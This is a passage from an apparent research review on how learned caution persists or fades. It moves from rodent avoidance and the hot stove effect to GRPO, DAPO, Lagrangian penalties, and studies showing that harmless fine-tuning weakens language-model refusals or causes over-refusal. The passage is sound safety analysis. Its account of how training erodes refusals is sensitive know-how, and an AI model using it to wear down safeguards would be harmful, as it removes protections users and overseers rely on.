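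A model published by Moutoussis and others in 2008 reproduces this pattern. It divides the time between light and shock into a chain of states, and early shocks give all of them a bad value. An animal that jumps from the first state rarely visits the later ones, so their values hardly change. Sometimes it jumps a little late and passes through the third state unharmed, which makes that state's value slightly less bad. It then jumps later and later until it stops jumping. If the experimenter blocks the jump, the animal has to go through the whole chain and learns much faster. The block only has to reduce the fear enough that the animal starts to wait and learn the rest without it.

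Moutoussis and colleagues use Bayes' rule to make the argument general. Let $p$ be a learner's belief that a situation is safe, and $q$ the chance that a visit would pass without harm if the situation were dangerous. After one harmless visit, the belief becomes

$$p' = \frac{p}{p + q\,(1-p)}$$

This is larger than $p$ unless the learner was already certain or thought that danger never does harm. Suppose someone thinks a place has a 5% chance of being safe, and that if it is dangerous, it would hurt them on half of their visits. One harmless visit raises the 5% to about 10%, and five raise it to 63%. With no visits, it stays at 5%.

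On this account, avoidance can greatly slow how quickly a learner corrects a mistaken fear, but it can't make the fear grow. Yet anxiety disorders do grow, and they often don't fade on their own. Moutoussis and colleagues suggest that some people treat a harmless visit as a near miss, so they become more afraid after evidence that should reassure them. More harmless visits would not help such a learner.

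A lack of evidence that the danger has passed doesn't fully explain persistent caution in rats either. *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning* discusses Wistar-Kyoto rats, an anxiety-prone strain that avoids shocks so reliably that the rats rarely get a chance to notice when the shocks have stopped. But even after these rats had encountered evidence that the shocks had stopped and were avoiding less by the end of one session, they avoided again on the first trial of the next.

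Studies also conflict on whether long practice at avoidance makes fear harder to remove. *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model* compared rats trained for 8 days with rats trained for 20. The researchers then played the warning tone for four days without shocks, while a plastic barrier kept the rats off their safe platform. The rats with longer training froze more and later kept avoiding. They had also spent more days learning that the tone was a warning, so the avoidance itself may not be the cause. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* reports no such effect.

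### The hot stove effect

The rodents' fear was correct when they learned it, but a fear that is mistaken from the start can last just as long. Jerker Denrell and James March, who study how organisations learn, described this in 2001 as the *hot stove effect*. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, or on a cold one either.

Suppose an option either pays 3 points or costs 1 point, with equal probability, so that it is worth 1 point on average. The alternative always pays 0. A learner tries the option once, and then keeps choosing it unless its average result falls below 0. Half of all learners lose a point on the first try, get an average of −1 and never return. A few of the others give up later after a run of losses. If $x$ is the chance that a learner ever gives up, then

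$$x = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}x^4$$

The first term covers an immediate loss. The second covers a first win, after which the learner's total has to fall by four points, one at a time, before the learner gives up. The solution is about 0.54, so about 54% of learners permanently reject the better option. If every learner had to try that option 20 times before judging it, fewer than 1% would have an average below 0.

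Learners calculate correctly from the results they have, but their estimates are biased by when they stop collecting more. Someone who overrates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake, while someone who underrates it stops choosing it and never gets another result. Requiring twenty tries would fix this in a game with small stakes, but not where a bad result is a fatal crash.

Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, found a related bias in simulated agents. They gave an ordinary reinforcement learner a second system that learned only about punishment and pushed the agent to withdraw. A weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1 set this fear system's influence. One maze offered a reward of 0.1 on the left and 1 on the right, but the way to the right led through painful states with a penalty of at least 0.5. The right was still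 slightly better after discounting for delay. Agents without the fear system reached the two rewards about equally often. As the fixed weight on fear increased, agents visited the right less, and its large reward had less effect on their value estimates for the states leading to it.

In a second maze, a moderate weight of 0.5 reduced the agents' pain but made them slower to reach the goal, and a weight of 0.9 made them worse on both counts. Mahajan and colleagues got a better compromise by letting the weight, $\omega$, rise and fall with the agent's recent prediction errors. This agent was almost as safe as the one with a fixed weight of 0.5, and much more efficient. The same rule best accounted for people's choices and reaction times in a virtual reality task with mild electric shocks.

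This rule may be risky when avoidance works well. Prediction errors are small once the agent understands the danger, but they can also be small because it has been staying away. In the second case, the rule would reduce fear's influence just when the agent had stopped receiving reminders of the danger.

In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) also kept fear in a separate memory. They trained this memory on examples of dangerous behaviour before the agent met any danger itself. The agent learned to avoid fatal states in a simulated walking task that gave no penalty for dying. Changing the threshold at which the memory triggered fear produced a range of behaviours that the researchers compare to anxiety disorders.

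### When caution lasts and when it drifts

A learner that no longer meets a danger stays cautious if nothing else changes what it learned about that danger. Caution stored in a table entry or a list of forbidden moves fully meets this condition, and a frozen network meets it for as long as it stays frozen. An ordinary network that keeps training does not, because learning other things changes the same weights, so its caution can drift. The caution may still survive if those updates happen to leave it alone or support it.

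In the model, the rodents' decline over 270 trials has a different cause from the racing driver's relapse. The animals stopped jumping because their late jumps gave them new, accurate evidence that the shocks had ended. The driver began to cut corners again while the penalty still applied. Both had gone a long time without harm, and a learner can't tell from that alone whether the danger has gone or its caution is working.

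To test the condition directly, researchers could give two agents the same experience of a danger, store the lesson in a list for one and in a network for the other, and count how often each repeated its mistake during later training. Shperberg and colleagues' warning about trained shields is in effect a prediction of the result.

The risks also call for different data. A learner with a mistaken fear needs to try what it avoids, where an error would do little damage, while a learner whose caution is drifting needs more examples of the danger. Too many of these examples can make it cautious in harmless cases as well, because the weights are shared. For example, a language model trained repeatedly on refusals can start to refuse ordinary requests.

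## Can the signal fade while danger cases are still in the training data?

Danger cases in the training data provide no signal about safety when every answer to them scores the same, or when the penalty for danger has fallen to zero. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is prone to the first problem, and methods that adjust the penalty during training are prone to the second.

### How GRPO scores an answer

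GRPO turns the score $r_i$ of each answer in a group into an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the push. Suppose a safe answer scores 1 and a harmful answer scores 0. If a model refuses a harmful request seven times out of eight, the mean score is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Each refusal gets an advantage of +0.38 and the harmful answer gets −2.65, so a single failure leads to a strong correction. If the model refuses all eight times, every refusal gets an advantage of zero.

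Chen and colleagues give the chance of a mixed group as $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$. This follows if the answers are independent, because all $G$ are then safe with probability $p^G$, all are harmful with probability $(1-p)^G$, and every other group is mixed. The table compares groups of two sizes.

| Chance that an answer is safe | Mixed groups, 8 answers | Mixed groups, 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | nearly 100% |
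| 90% | 57.0% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 47.4% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% | 6.2% |

Larger groups catch more of the rare failures, but 64 answers cost about eight times as much to generate as eight.

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so applying it to an average over many prompts can be misleading. Suppose a model is safe 99% of the time on each of 1,000 harmful prompts. With eight answers per prompt, about 77 of the 1,000 groups will be mixed. Now suppose another model always refuses 990 of the prompts and always complies with the other ten. Its average is also 99%, but it produces no mixed groups, so GRPO never corrects the ten failures.

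Uniform groups are common. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, examined a GRPO run on mathematics problems with eight answers per problem. Of 16,882 training steps, 58.8% produced groups with uniform scores, and the share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. These groups included problems the model always got wrong as well as ones it always got right. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls such groups "silent" and notes that their prompts can still be important.

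Scores on a finer scale cause a different problem. Suppose four refusals score 0.97 and four score 0.99. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these into advantages of −1 and +1, the same advantages that four harmful answers and four safe ones would get. The model still gets a full-strength signal from the harmful prompt, but about how it words a refusal, not whether it refuses.

### Does a behaviour decay when nothing corrects it?

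A group whose responses all get the same reward contributes no reward gradient, so it neither strengthens nor weakens the behaviour. Any decay has to come from something else, such as updates on other prompts that change the shared weights.

Chen and colleagues treat the all-safe case as saturation, meaning that the model has little left to learn from the prompt. They don't claim that safe behaviour then decays. In their preliminary experiments, about half of the groups of eight answers were entirely harmful. Their results therefore show that GRPO can fail to teach safe behaviour, but not that it can make a model lose safe behaviour it has already learned.

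The best evidence on decay comes from training on mathematics problems. In *MCPO*, Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with sixteen answers per problem. At each step, they noted which problems the model had answered correctly all sixteen times and retested those problems after the next update. Accuracy on them fell from 100% to about 95% on average, which they attribute to updates from other problems.

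Luck could explain much of this drop. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time has a 44% chance of getting it right sixteen times in a row, and its next sixteen answers will probably include a mistake even without training in between. If true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the problems with perfect scores would have an average success rate of 17/18, or about 94%. Liao and colleagues found that success rates cluster near 0 and 1, so luck probably explains less than this calculation suggests. Sampling new answers from the unchanged model would show how much of the drop is due to luck.

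*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a better comparison. All of its runs started from the same saved version of a model and used the same set of problems, which the model had mastered, so luck in choosing the problems affects every run equally. One run brought the problems back into training at once, and the others waited 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. When the problems returned in a delayed run, fewer of them were still at sixteen out of sixteen than in the immediate run at the same step, and the gap grew with the delay.

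This shows that further practice on mastered problems is useful. It is weaker evidence that performance on them decays without practice, because early practice may also have improved performance on problems that were not yet solved reliably.

The training signal also seems to return when a model starts making mistakes again. Qin and colleagues found both correct and incorrect answers in 269 of 1,275 reviews of previously mastered problems, about 21%. Luck affects this figure too, but the model had something to learn from in each of these reviews. When reviews made up about 2% of the training prompts, the model's average score on eight benchmarks was 64.1, compared with 60.3 under ordinary GRPO.

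If safety works in the same way, a decline from 99.9% to 99% on 1,000 harmful prompts would raise the expected number of mixed groups from 8 to 77. At 90% there would be 570. Safety should settle where the corrections from these groups balance the drift, which may be slightly below its peak. This is an inference from mathematics problems, and refusals may drift at a different rate. A mathematical solution can go wrong at any of many steps, so refusing may well be more stable.

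The correction also depends on when training returns to a prompt. Many training runs use each prompt only once per pass through the data, so a run with a single pass never returns to it. Even with several passes, a model could go from nearly always refusing a request to nearly always complying before the prompt comes up again. The group would then be uniform again, and the period when GRPO could have corrected the change would have passed.

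### What still acts on a uniform group

When the rewards for a prompt are all equal, two other terms in the training objective can still affect how the model responds to it. The KL penalty limits how far the model moves from an earlier version, called the reference model. Some versions of GRPO also include an entropy bonus to keep the model's answers varied.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested training on only uniform prompts. From a standard set of mathematics problems, the researchers selected 190 that a small model either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. With this many attempts, a uniform result is much less likely to be luck. During GRPO training on these problems, the advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates. The training mainly kept the model close to its reference version and did little to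 improve its ability.

By analogy with mathematics, harmful prompts that a model always refuses would also hold it near its reference version, though this is an inference. The KL penalty supports refusal if the reference model already refuses harmful requests, but it pulls the model back towards its old harmful answers if the reference dates from before safety training. It also gives no direct protection on requests that are absent from the data. Chen and colleagues add an extra KL penalty on harmless prompts only, partly to avoid restricting the changes that safety requires on harmful ones.

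The entropy bonus can weaken safe behaviour more directly. Chen and colleagues prove that when a set of harmful answers all receive the same reward, the KL penalty and the entropy bonus together push the model towards

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda_{\text{KL}}}{\lambda_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_H}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's probability of giving answer $y$, and $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ and $\lambda_H$ set the strengths of the two terms. Since $\alpha$ is less than 1, rare answers become more common. Chen and colleagues use this to explain why harmful answers can become more varied while GRPO fails to reduce them.

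The same algebra applies to safe answers. Chen and colleagues give the two terms equal strength, so $\alpha = 1/2$ and each probability is replaced by its square root before rescaling. Suppose a reference model has only two possible answers, and it refuses 99% of the time and complies 1%. The square roots are about 0.995 and 0.1, so refusals would fall to 91% if nothing else acted on the model. In practice the reward would counteract the drop earlier, because at 91% more than half of all groups of eight would contain a harmful answer. The example is very simplified, but it shows that a model can drift on a danger case without any interference from other prompts.

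*COPO* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives groups with identical scores a reward signal by comparing them with the rest of the batch. It calculates a second advantage from how far a prompt's average score is above or below the batch average. Eight refusals of a harmful prompt would then reinforce refusal as long as the model did worse on other prompts. This signal would also disappear if the model did perfectly on every prompt in the batch.

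General fixes for vanishing advantages may not be enough to teach safety. Chen and colleagues tested three such fixes on an 8-billion-parameter model, averaging its error rates on three tests of harmful compliance and one of over-refusal. The average error was 16.1% to 16.5% with the fixes, compared with 15.5% for ordinary GRPO. The researchers' own method, which adds safe reference answers for the model to imitate, reduced it to 1.9%.

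### Discarding prompts with uniform scores

Uniform groups provide no reward signal, so developers have a good reason to drop them. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, does this through *dynamic sampling*. It generates answers to more prompts than it needs, discards prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong, and repeats until the batch is full. Adding this step raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50.

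Whether discarding prompts removes GRPO's ability to correct a decline depends on when the filter acts. As published, DAPO's dynamic sampling draws each new batch from the full set of prompts and filters only after scoring the answers. Suppose a model always refuses a certain harmful request, so DAPO discards that group of answers. The discarded group provided no reward gradient, so the filter removes no correction. If the refusals later weaken and DAPO draws the prompt again, the group will probably contain both refusals and compliant answers, so DAPO will keep it and training can still correct the decline.

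A permanent filter would remove the signal. Suppose a team deletes every harmful prompt that its model has mastered, to avoid generating answers that teach it nothing. If the model's refusal rate on those prompts later falls to 50%, no mixed group will appear and nothing in training will reveal the change. The danger cases were in the original data, but deleting them has the same effect as leaving them out from the start.

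Some methods fall between these extremes. Yu and colleagues describe one called GRESO, which uses a prompt's past results to predict whether it will be uninformative and, if so, skips it before generating any answers. Such a filter can detect a decline only if it sometimes checks the prompts it would otherwise skip.

Filtering can also remove the KL penalty on mastered prompts. DAPO itself has no KL penalty, because its developers dropped it to let reasoning models move far from their starting point. But if a team added dynamic sampling to a version of GRPO with a KL penalty, the penalty would no longer apply to any discarded prompt. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises DAPO for concentrating training on a narrow band of medium-difficulty problems and not preserving a signal for those the model can already solve.

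Models lose some skills under DAPO. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) followed a small model through DAPO training and found that it could still solve most of the problems it could solve before. By step 300, however, the problems it could no longer solve outnumbered the ones it had become able to solve on five of six benchmarks.

The filter may not be responsible for this. Qin and colleagues found that a model trained with ordinary GRPO, which has no filter, also got a growing number of previously solved problems wrong. If DAPO's filter caused much additional forgetting, reviewing mastered problems should help DAPO more than GRPO, but review raised the average benchmark score by 3.4 points with DAPO and 3.8 points with GRPO. These scores measure more than forgetting, but they provide no evidence that the filter makes it worse.

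### When the penalty for danger falls to zero

Researchers in constrained reinforcement learning call the measure of danger the *cost* and the adjustable penalty weight $\lambda$ the *Lagrange multiplier*. The cost might be the number of times a robot touches an obstacle in an episode. The usual rule for updating the multiplier after each round of training is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{cost} - \text{limit})\big)$$

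where $\eta$ sets how quickly the penalty changes. Suppose the limit is 25 contacts per episode, the robot averages 15, and $\eta$ is 0.01. Each update then lowers $\lambda$ by 0.1, so it falls from 1 to 0 in ten updates. The obstacles are as dangerous as before, and the data still contain 15 contacts per episode.

Stooke and colleagues rescale the objective to weight reward by $1/(1+\lambda)$ and cost by $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. In this example, the weight on cost falls from one half to zero. The robot then trains on reward alone until its average cost passes 25. If the average jumps to 35, $\lambda$ takes another ten updates to return to 1.

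The training system can still estimate the danger accurately while $\lambda$ is zero. Stooke and colleagues train a separate network to predict future cost, and that network can keep learning from every contact.

To explain why cost and penalty oscillate, Stooke and colleagues build on an older analysis in which the policy's parameters $x$ move like a weight on a spring:

$$\ddot{x} + A\dot{x} + \alpha\, g(x)\,\nabla g(x) = 0$$

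Here $g$ is the cost minus the limit, $\alpha$ is the speed at which the penalty changes, and $A$ is the damping, which slows the motion. The penalty grows while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost falls back to the limit. It is then too strong and pushes the cost well below the limit. The penalty then shrinks, and the cycle repeats if the damping is weak.

A faster penalty makes the swings smaller and shorter. But at the fastest settings that Stooke and colleagues tested, the penalty jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. Their solution was a PID controller, a standard tool in engineering:

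$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P(\text{cost} - \text{limit}) + K_I I + K_D D\big)$$

The term $I$ is a running total of how far the cost has been above or below the limit, with a minimum of zero, and works like the original rule. The $K_P$ term responds immediately to the current cost. $D$ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost has fallen. The three constants set the strength of each response.

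They tested the controller in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The original rule caused oscillations or slow recovery from overshoot in most environments. Adding the $K_P$ term reduced total violations in all four environments they studied closely, except when the penalty already changed very quickly. In a further test in one of these environments, adding the $K_D$ term removed the overshoot.

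The controller lets the penalty $\lambda$ fall while the robot is safe. With the cost at 15 and the limit at 25, the $K_P$ term is negative and lowers $\lambda$ further. The controller helps because the penalty rises again quickly once the cost passes the limit. Only the $K_D$ term can raise the penalty before then, by responding to a rising cost.

Later methods also reduce the oscillation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) does this with a more general controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The original rule and the PID version are special cases of this controller. The researchers have tested it only in simulation.

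Another approach adds a second penalty that grows with the square of the violation. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) found that this made training more stable and brought the policy within its limit sooner, with $\lambda$ at zero. A zero multiplier is less worrying here, because the second penalty takes effect as soon as the policy breaks the limit.

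Another weakness of a single multiplier is that good behaviour in most places lowers the penalty everywhere. A robot that rarely hits anything in open space would face a smaller penalty in the one corridor where it still crashes. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* instead trains a network to set a different multiplier for each state. Across eight tasks, its method broke the safety limits less often during training than earlier methods, including the PID controller. The network shares weights across states, so its multipliers for places the robot no longer visits might also drift.

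A falling multiplier can be acceptable. A limit of 25 means the designers accept up to 25 contacts per episode, so a robot that moves from 15 to 25 in return for more reward is doing what they asked. The harm comes when the robot goes above 25 and stays there until the penalty rises enough to bring contacts back down. Stooke and colleagues measure this by adding up only the excess above the limit throughout training.

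Designers who want no contacts can set the limit to zero. The cost is never negative, so $\lambda$ can then never fall under the original rule. However, every contact raises $\lambda$ permanently, and the robot may eventually become too cautious to do its task.

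## Do refusals weaken when later training contains nothing to refuse?

Language models often refuse less after developers train them further on harmless tasks. This later training, called *fine-tuning*, usually uses a fairly small set of examples for a particular job. The drop in refusals can be large when the model learns to imitate written answers, and it is usually much smaller when the model learns from rewards for its own answers.

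Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) that fine-tuning on harmless data alone can weaken a chat model's safety training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, note that another group has since found the same in the Mistral-7B family. They also cite an experiment with two rounds of training, one on a task and one on safety. Safety declined more when the task came second, as one would expect if refusals need recent safety training to persist.

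### Three harmless tasks in a row

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned two chat models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks in sequence: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and they tried all six orders. After each task, they gave the model 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and a second model judged whether each answer was harmful.

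On average, the harmful compliance rate rose from 5.8% to 33.5% on Llama and from 52.1% to 68.7% on Mistral. It ended above its starting level in every order, but the size of the rise varied widely.

| Order of tasks | Llama after task 1 | Llama after task 2 | Llama after task 3 | Mistral after task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 30.4% | 30.4% | 43.3% | 76.2% |
| Summaries, code, science | 28.7% | 30.4% | 52.1% | 74.6% |
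| Code, science, summaries | 30.4% | 34.6% | 33.8% | 73.8% |
| Science, code, summaries | 10.4% | 22.1% | 27.9% | 62.5% |
| Summaries, science, code | 28.7% | 38.8% | 24.6% | 67.1% |
| Science, summaries, code | 10.4% | 22.1% | 19.6% | 57.9% |

Science questions added less than 5 points to Llama's rate of harmful answers when they came first, but 13 and 22 points when they came last. Code raised the rate by about 25 points as the first task and lowered it as the last. The drop may not mean that code restored any refusals, because the test counts only harmful answers, and a model fresh from code training might attempt a harmful request but produce something useless. Whatever the cause, the rate after a single task can be a poor guide to the rate after a full sequence.

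Later training doesn't need to be varied to weaken refusals. When the researchers trained only on code, in three batches totalling 5,000 examples, harmful compliance rose by 22.9 points on Llama and 17.5 on Mistral. Average compliance over the six orders also rose on three sets of harmful requests other than HarmBench. On one of these, JailbreakBench, it rose from 3.0% to 25.3% on Llama and from 41.0% to 73.5% on Mistral.

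The models also refused fewer harmless requests. The table below shows refusals on OR-Bench, which includes harmful requests and harmless ones that look risky. The figures after training are averages over three of the six orders, and the harmful set has only 60 requests.

| Share of requests refused | Llama before | Llama after | Mistral before | Mistral after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 97% | 64% | 72% | 15% |
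| Harmless but risky-looking | 72% | 11% | 13% | 4% |

The models seem to have become less likely to refuse in general, rather than losing knowledge of what is harmful. Llama initially refused almost everything that looked dangerous. After training, it refused far fewer harmful requests, but it also answered harmless ones much more often, which was an improvement. The gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 25 to 53 points, so by this measure it distinguished them better than before. Mistral's gap shrank from 59 points to 11, and it ended up refusing very little of anything.

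The models could learn the three tasks without this loss. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed examples of refusals into the same training, the models learned the tasks about as well. The size of the loss also depends on the model. In a third model, Gemma-2-9B, harmful compliance rose from 2.1% to an average of 8.5% over the six task orders, with a worst case of 15.4%. All three models are small, and automated judges scored every answer without a human check.

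### Why the first words matter

A language model generates each fragment of text based on what it has already written, so an answer that opens with "I cannot" will almost certainly be a refusal. In a later paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues argued that safety training is fragile because it mostly affects these first few fragments. Later training that changes how answers begin can change whether the model refuses.

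This account suggests that harmless fine-tuning does more than leave refusals without practice. When a model learns from written answers, training minimises

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the fragment at position $t$ of the written answer, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The first term makes the written answer's opening more probable. Probabilities add up to 1, so other openings, including "I cannot", become less probable on that prompt. Every harmless example therefore rewards getting straight to work, and shared weights can carry that habit over to harmful requests.

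Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, found the pattern the account predicts. They studied *agents*, models that act through tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Before fine-tuning, every refusal Llama-3.1-8B gave on their web test began with "I cannot", and 86% of its refusals on a code test began with "I can't". After fine-tuning on harmless web tasks, the model's most probable openings for a harmful task started to carry it out.

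They then made the fine-tuned agents begin every answer with "I can't". On the web test, refusals of harmful tasks rose from 0% to 100%. On the code test, they rose only from 2.6% to 11.1%, although the share of harmful tasks completed fell from 63.4% to 48.1%. The opening words therefore determined whether the agent refused on the web test but had much less effect on refusals in code. The phrase also reduced success on harmless tasks, from 22.4% to 10.3% on the web and from 84.3% to 46.8% in code.

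Hahm and colleagues got better results by searching automatically for an opening phrase that made the agent refuse harmful tasks while still completing harmless ones. With the best phrases, the agent refused far more harmful tasks, and its success on harmless ones fell by less than 2%. Since the agent received the same phrase for both kinds of task, it must still have had some way to tell them apart. So it had kept some of what it had learned in safety training, but harmless fine-tuning had at least weakened the link between recognising a harmful task and refusing it.

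### Agents that refuse less and agents that do more

An agent may complete more harmful tasks after fine-tuning because it has become more competent, not less cautious, since a harmful task is often as hard to carry out as a harmless one. Hahm and colleagues report both the share of harmful tasks that an agent refused and the share it completed, which makes it possible to separate the two explanations. The agent neither refused nor completed the remaining tasks.

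| Model and test | Refused | Completed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 31.8% → 7.9% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 44.4% → 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.2% → 12.7% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 82.5% → 30.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 40.1% → 37.0% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 29.9% → 21.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash, code | 19.9% → 3.2% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 29.9% → 19.0% |

Lost refusals account for well over half of the rise in completed harmful tasks for Llama and Gemini, but only about a quarter for GPT-4o-mini. Qwen refused more harmful web tasks after fine-tuning but still completed four times as many as before, because it had been so bad at using the web. All four agents became more dangerous in practice, but the evidence that refusals weakened is strong only for Llama and Gemini. On the code test, refusal rates fell by 3 to 17 points for all five models that the researchers fine-tuned.

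The problem also occurs in two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-flash, so it isn't confined to small open ones. But both are old, and two models are too few to tell whether size or better safety training protects refusals.

### When the model learns from its own answers

Most of this evidence comes from models that learned to imitate written answers. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes its own answers and a program checks them. For example, a correct solution to a mathematics problem scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. This training also contains no harmful requests.

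In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) found that refusals survive this kind of training. They compared six models trained this way on mathematics or code, each with the version it started from. They also tested two models that other teams had fine-tuned on written solutions to reasoning problems. All the models were from the Qwen2.5 family and had 7 or 32 billion parameters. The tests contained 1,418 prompts in five sets, covering hate speech, controversial topics, physical safety, harmful questions and a broad mix of harmful requests.

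Training by reward lowered the rate of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 4.1. Training on written solutions raised it by 24.8 points. On a separate scale of harmfulness from 0 to 4, scores changed by an average of −0.02 with rewards and +0.83 with written solutions.

The six reward-trained models differ in ways their average does not show. The table gives the share of harmful answers across all 1,418 prompts, calculated from Cho and colleagues' results for each set.

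| Starting model | Later training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reward, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reward, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reward, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reward, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reward, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reward, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
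| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Written solutions (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Written solutions (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The whole improvement comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had few refusals to lose because it had no instruction training and gave harmful answers to most of the requests at the start. The other four models all got slightly worse. The three "Instruct" models matter most here because they had already learned to follow instructions as chat models, and their rates of harmful answers rose by 0.7 to 4.0 points. Most of these changes are small enough to be chance, but the 32-billion-parameter model's probably isn't. On the largest test set, its rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, with standard errors of about 1 point.

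Training by reward still compares much better. From the same 32-billion-parameter starting model, it added 4 points, while training on written solutions added 15 and 34. These runs also used different data, so the method may not explain the whole difference. The statistical test checked only whether harmful answers had increased on average, so a high p-value means that the pooled data showed no increase, not that every model kept its refusals.

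### What the proof assumes

Cho and colleagues also give a proof that safety stays constant under certain conditions. They treat an answer as having two stages. The model first chooses a path $r$, meaning a general pattern for the answer, and then fills in the words. On prompt $x$, each path has a fixed probability $g_x(r)$ of earning the reward and a fixed probability $s_x(r)$ of being safe. Training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ then leads to the policy

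$$p^*(r\mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x)\,e^{g_x(r)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths that earn the reward become more common, and paths that don't become rarer. Writing $w$ for the factor $e^{g_x(r)/\beta}$, the change in the share of safe answers is at most

$$\frac{|\mathrm{Cov}(s_x, w)|}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

with both quantities measured on the starting model. If success and safety are statistically independent across paths, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. Cho and colleagues argue that well-designed rewards, which give nothing outside the target task, can achieve this.

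Independence is plausible for algebra problems, where a correct solution is as likely to be harmful as a wrong one. It is less plausible for agents, because an agent that refuses a task never earns the reward for completing it. On any prompt that the agent sometimes refuses, refusing is the safest response but always fails, so training would remove the refusals. The change could then spread to other prompts, because the same weights handle them all.

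Cho and colleagues also prove that when independence fails, safety can change by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ measures how far training moves the policy. This limit can be very loose. Suppose a model solves a problem 80% of the time, and training with a very weak KL penalty leaves only the successful paths. Then $\chi^2 = 1/0.8 - 1 = 0.25$, and the limit allows the share of safe answers to change by 50 percentage points. For a problem that the model solved half the time, the limit is 100 points, so it doesn't rule out any change.

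The bigger difficulty is that refusals matter on prompts that never appear in this training. The formula for $p^*$ describes the best policy on a prompt where both the reward and the KL penalty apply. If training contains only mathematics, neither applies to harmful requests, so the objective doesn't determine how the model answers them. Those answers change only as a side effect of updates on other prompts. The independence assumption doesn't cover this side effect, so the measured results are better evidence than the proof.

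### Moving the model less

Two other groups offer an explanation that does apply to absent prompts. They compare models using the *KL divergence*, the quantity behind the KL penalty. For two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ over possible answers $y$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

This is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that on-policy training causes less forgetting because it changes the model less. In their simplest experiment, they took a small network that had learned to classify pictures of clothes and handwritten digits, and trained it to say whether a digit was even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit. Suppose the network sees a 4 and gives "4" a probability of 60%, "2" 19%, "8" 1% and odd digits 20% in total. Reward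 training only has to remove the odd answers. If it scales up the even answers in proportion, "4" rises to 75%, and the new probabilities have a KL divergence of $\log(1/0.8) \approx 0.22$ from the old ones. Training on written labels might instead teach the network to answer "8" every time, which is just as correct but gives a much larger divergence of $\log(1/0.01) \approx 4.6$.

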